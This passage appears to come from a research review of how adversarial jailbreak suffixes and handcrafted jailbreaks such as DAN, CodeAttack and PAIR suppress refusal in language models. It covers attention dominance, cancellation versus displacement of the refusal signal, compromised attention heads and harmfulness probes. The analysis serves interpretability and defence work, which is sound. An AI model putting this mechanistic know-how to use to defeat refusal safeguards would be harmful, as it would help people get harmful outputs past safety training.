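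Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif's dominance score includes every head in a layer, not only the eight that Arditi and colleagues selected, and does not require a refusal direction. It therefore also captures information that becomes a refusal signal only after an MLP processes it. However, the score cannot distinguish information that bears on refusal from other information.

Arditi and colleagues chose a suffix that already worked on many requests, so they could not compare it with less universal ones. The larger sample also let Ben-Tov and colleagues compare the two kinds within the same model. Their results support the explanation that some suffixes are more universal because they have more control over what reaches the last template tokens, which makes their success depend less on the preceding request.

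## Where the attention account and the refusal-direction account agree and differ

The dominance score and the refusal direction measure different things. Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures the size of the suffix's contribution but not the direction in which it moves the model.

A suffix could weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the request, so that the information that normally triggers refusal doesn't arrive (displacement). It could also add a component that points away from refusal and offsets the request's contribution (cancellation). The dominance score can be the same in both cases.

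### Displacement and cancellation

Suppose again that each vector has only two numbers and that the refusal direction is $(0,1)$, so the second number is the refusal signal. Without a suffix, the request contributes a refusal signal of 1.

| | Suffix | Request | Rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | $(3,-1)$ | $(0.5,1)$ | $(0.5,0)$ | $(4,0)$ |
| Displacement | $(3,0)$ | $(0.5,0)$ | $(0.5,0)$ | $(4,0)$ |

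In both rows, the suffix has a dominance score of 0.75, the request and the rest have 0.125 each, and the total contains no refusal signal. With cancellation, the request still contributes a refusal signal, but the suffix offsets it. With displacement, the request still contributes something, but no refusal signal. This is possible because a contribution is a sum over many heads, and the heads that normally carry the refusal signal may have shifted their attention to the suffix while others still attend to the request. The eight heads that Arditi and colleagues examined behaved much like this.

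The change in the refusal signal that a suffix causes in one attention layer splits into three terms:

$$\hat r\cdot\left(a^{\text{with}}-a^{\text{without}}\right)=\hat r\cdot c_{\text{suffix}}+\hat r\cdot\Delta c_{\text{request}}+\hat r\cdot\Delta c_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $\Delta c$ is the change in a group's contribution when the suffix is present. Cancellation makes the suffix term negative, and displacement makes the request term negative. In the table, each accounts for the whole drop of 1, but a real suffix could do both. A suffix that receives a lot of attention may take it from the request or from an attention sink at the start of the prompt. If it comes from the sink, the request loses little.

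### What the knockout and the defence can tell apart

Ben-Tov and colleagues did not design their interventions to distinguish displacement from cancellation, so the predictions that follow are inferences from the arithmetic rather than experimental results.

The knockout should restore refusal either way, because it both removes the suffix's contribution and returns attention to the request. If a head gives the suffix a weight of 0.98 and the request 0.02, and the request would supply 2 units of refusal signal at full weight, the head supplies only 0.04 units. Blocking the suffix before the softmax raises the request's weight to 1, so the head supplies the full 2 units.

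The scaling defence does not change the attention weights in that layer, so cancellation and displacement lead to different predictions. If the defence halves the suffix's contribution in the cancellation row, the total becomes $(2.5,0.5)$ and half of the refusal signal returns. In the displacement row, the total becomes $(2.5,0)$, with no refusal signal. The head in the previous example would still supply 0.04. The defence's success against most of the tested jailbreaks therefore supports cancellation.

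It isn't decisive, partly because the defence may still shift attention to the request in later layers. The suffix could also make compliance more likely without opposing the refusal direction. Its first number, the 3 in both rows, might activate MLPs that promote answering. Shrinking that number would then weaken the jailbreak even if the refusal signal stayed at zero.

### Attention sinks and the refusal direction

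*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* connects the two accounts more directly. In its experiments, attention sinks that form on suffix tokens shift the residual stream along the refusal direction, and these shifts add up across layers until the stream is much less aligned with refusal. Weakening the sinks' influence reduced attack success by up to 84%, and strengthening it increased attack success by up to 276%. The pattern held in several models and for several suffix-generation methods, not only GCG.

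Cancellation, in which the suffix adds a component opposing the refusal direction, more naturally explains a shift that begins at the suffix tokens. But a suffix that acts as an attention sink also takes attention from other tokens. If this keeps the model from passing on information that the request is harmful, it lowers the refusal signal too.

A sink also differs from a dominant token, because the study defines sinks by the attention they receive, while the dominance score also counts the vector that each token supplies. An ordinary sink can receive a large attention weight and contribute almost nothing to the output. A suffix made of such sinks could draw attention away from the request without dominating the attention output. The sink result therefore supports the view that suffixes act through attention, but it doesn't confirm that the most dominant suffixes have the strongest sinks.

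### Push and sideways movement

The push that Ball and colleagues measured is the total drop along the refusal direction, so it includes both displacement and cancellation. Its close association with jailbreak success on new requests is compatible with either mechanism.

Ball and colleagues' measure of sideways movement, at right angles to the refusal direction, is more relevant to hijacking. A suffix that supplies most of the attention output should cause a lot of sideways movement, because little of its content is likely to concern refusal. When they considered sideways movement alone, more of it was associated with greater success in all four models, though only barely in Vicuna. Once they accounted for the push, the association reversed in Vicuna and Llama 2. Sideways movement may therefore be mostly a by-product of a strong suffix, with movement along the refusal direction contributing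 more to its success. The measure can't confirm this because it is only a length, so it combines movement that favours compliance with movement that has no effect on it.

In Llama 3.2, the refusal measures explained 19% of the variation in jailbreak success. That share rose to 66% when the statistical model also allowed each suffix and each request its own baseline success rate, so suffixes and requests differ in consistent ways that the refusal measures don't capture. Adding the dominance score to the same statistical model would show whether it accounts for some of those differences.

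Ball and colleagues also found suffixes that failed on the request for which GCG had produced them but worked on others. Hijacking could explain this if requests vary in how much they contribute at the last template tokens, since a moderately dominant suffix would then outweigh weaker requests but not a strong one. It explains transfer between models less well. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2, and a larger push in Qwen was again associated with success. Ben-Tov and colleagues' correlations compare suffixes within one model, so they don't imply that a suffix that dominates one model's attention will dominate another's.

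### Heads that lose the signal and heads that keep it

Researchers need to know how much each part of the prompt adds to or subtracts from the refusal signal to separate the terms in the equation. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, came close to measuring this in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used several kinds of attack, including GCG, and kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the attacked version. This left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3, from about 10,000 attack samples.

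Yin and colleagues took the refusal direction in a middle layer and traced it back through the matrices of the earlier attention heads. This gave them, for each head, the direction along which that head's output contributes to the later refusal signal. They then compared the heads' activations along these directions for harmless requests, harmful requests and successful attacks.

Many of the heads that respond to harm (80 in Llama 3 and 43 in Llama 2) hardly changed under attack. Another 21 heads in Llama 3 and 20 in Llama 2, which Yin and colleagues call adversarially compromised, responded to plain harmful requests but lost that response under attack. More than 60% of these were in the first four layers. The safety-aligned heads, 17 in Llama 3 and 19 in Llama 2, were mostly in layers 5 to 12 and responded even more strongly under attack.

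The compromised heads can control refusal. When Yin and colleagues pushed the output of eight of them away from refusal, Llama 3 complied with 95% of plain harmful requests and Llama 2 with 82%. When they did the same to about 20 randomly chosen heads, the models complied with only 4% and 10%. Yin and colleagues do not claim that real attacks work solely through the compromised heads.

Next they divided each head's activation at the end of the prompt among the tokens it attends to. The score for token $j$ is

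$$z_j = w_j\,\frac{v_j\cdot r_h-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $w_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the vector that the head takes from the token, $r_h$ the head's own refusal direction, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation for harmless prompts. The text added by the attack had a median score of about −1.5 in the compromised heads and about +1.5 in the safety-aligned heads. The request's own tokens scored within 0.15 of zero in both groups.

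A token in the attack text can score negative without opposing refusal, because the formula compares each token with a harmless average. If that average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a token with a weight of 0.75 and no refusal component scores $0.75\times(0-1)/0.5=-1.5$. However, if ordinary text had merely displaced the request, the compromised heads' scores should have fallen to about zero, the level of harmless prompts. They fell below zero, which favours cancellation as the explanation. Displacement may also contribute, because the request scores near zero under attack, whereas the same heads respond clearly to harmful requests without an attack.

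The dominance score, summed over a layer, also doesn't distinguish between the two groups of heads. Attack text could dominate a compromised head and a safety-aligned head equally while lowering the refusal signal in one and raising it in the other. The score would then be high, but the net effect on refusal could be small.

The two accounts also describe effects at different depths. Ben-Tov and colleagues report their correlations for layers 20 and 21, well past the first four layers, where most of the compromised heads are. The models differ, so the layer numbers don't correspond exactly. But if early heads have already lost the refusal signal, strong dominance in later layers may partly result from that loss.

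### Whether the model still registers harm

A model that has stopped refusing may still represent the request as harmful. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the heads' refusal-related activation in the middle and later layers was on average 28% weaker under successful attacks than for plain harmful requests in Llama 3, and 44% weaker in Llama 2. Suppressing the safety-aligned heads reduced what remained by another 14% in Llama 3 and 18% in Llama 2, but much of the signal survived.

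Yin and colleagues then built a detector that uses such activations without further training. On SALAD-Bench, a set of adversarial prompts, it scored 0.976 with Gemma 2B on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances errors on harmful and harmless inputs. Counting the model's own refusals as detections gave 0.270. With Llama 2, the detector averaged only 0.752 over ten test sets. The high scores still show that a model can answer a harmful prompt even when its activations contain enough information to identify the prompt as harmful.

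Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests and found that effective ones lowered perceived harmfulness in most of the models. They measured this as similarity to a harmfulness vector, the average difference between harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them. The size of the reduction was not clearly related to how well a type of jailbreak worked. Among GCG suffixes, by contrast, push and success are strongly related, perhaps because suffixes from one search method vary in fewer ways than jailbreaks of different types, such as role-plays and poems.

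The disagreement is partly about what counts as a model registering harm. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery computed their main harmfulness vector at the end of the instruction. Adding it made models refuse harmless questions, so it resembles the refusal direction and may not isolate a judgement about harm. According to Ifebi and colleagues' summary, a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the instruction's tokens and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens after it, and showed that jailbreaks can change one without the other.

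Ifebi and colleagues applied this distinction to jailbreaks in other languages. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise harmful requests from the vector at the last template token. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For all but the least widely used languages, the probes scored at least 0.85 at separating harmful from harmless requests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These included some languages in which the models often complied. In those languages, information about harm had reached the last position but did not produce a strong enough refusal signal.

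An adversarial suffix comes after the request, so it leaves intact whatever the request's own vectors encode about harm, even if almost none of that information reaches the last template tokens. A measurement at the final token can therefore show a large drop in perceived harmfulness while one at the request's own tokens shows none. The measurement position has to be exact, because the last token of the user's text in an attacked prompt belongs to the suffix.

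### Jailbreaks that work in other ways

Ben-Tov and colleagues found less hijacking in handcrafted jailbreaks than in GCG suffixes. This makes sense because readable text can change how the model interprets a request. A role-play placed before the request can also alter the vectors of the request tokens, because they can all attend to it. The last template tokens could then attend to the request as usual but pick up a weaker refusal signal, so the jailbreak could work without a high dominance score.

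Different types of jailbreak may still leave a model in a similar state. For each type, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery computed a jailbreak vector, the average change it causes in the model's activations at the end of the instruction. In the four models most vulnerable to jailbreaks, the average cosine similarity between vectors of different types was 0.49 to 0.66. Subtracting one type's vector while the model processed another type often restored refusal, much more reliably than subtracting a random vector. This worked in both directions between readable jailbreaks and GCG.

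Most of the jailbreak vectors pointed away from harmfulness, so subtracting them adds back some of the harmfulness signal, which may explain part of the effect. But when Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery removed the harmfulness component from the vectors, the vectors became only slightly less similar to one another. Readable jailbreaks and GCG suffixes evidently share something beyond a weaker harmfulness signal, and hijacking could be one way they produce it.

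*HARC* (2026) suggests that the state is not always the same. It tracks harmfulness and refusal separately, in both the prompt and the response, for three attacks. DAN, a role-play in which the model pretends to have no restrictions, lowered the refusal signal in the prompt but left the harmfulness signal intact. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, lowered both. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, made the harmfulness signal negative while the refusal signal was active.

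A simple refusal-direction account does not easily explain the PAIR result, because the model complied even though a refusal signal was active in the prompt. The four signals were distinct only in a band of layers and merged into a single axis elsewhere, so a study that uses one direction from one layer could miss the difference. In successful DAN and PAIR attacks, a strong refusal signal also appeared during the response, but too late to stop it.
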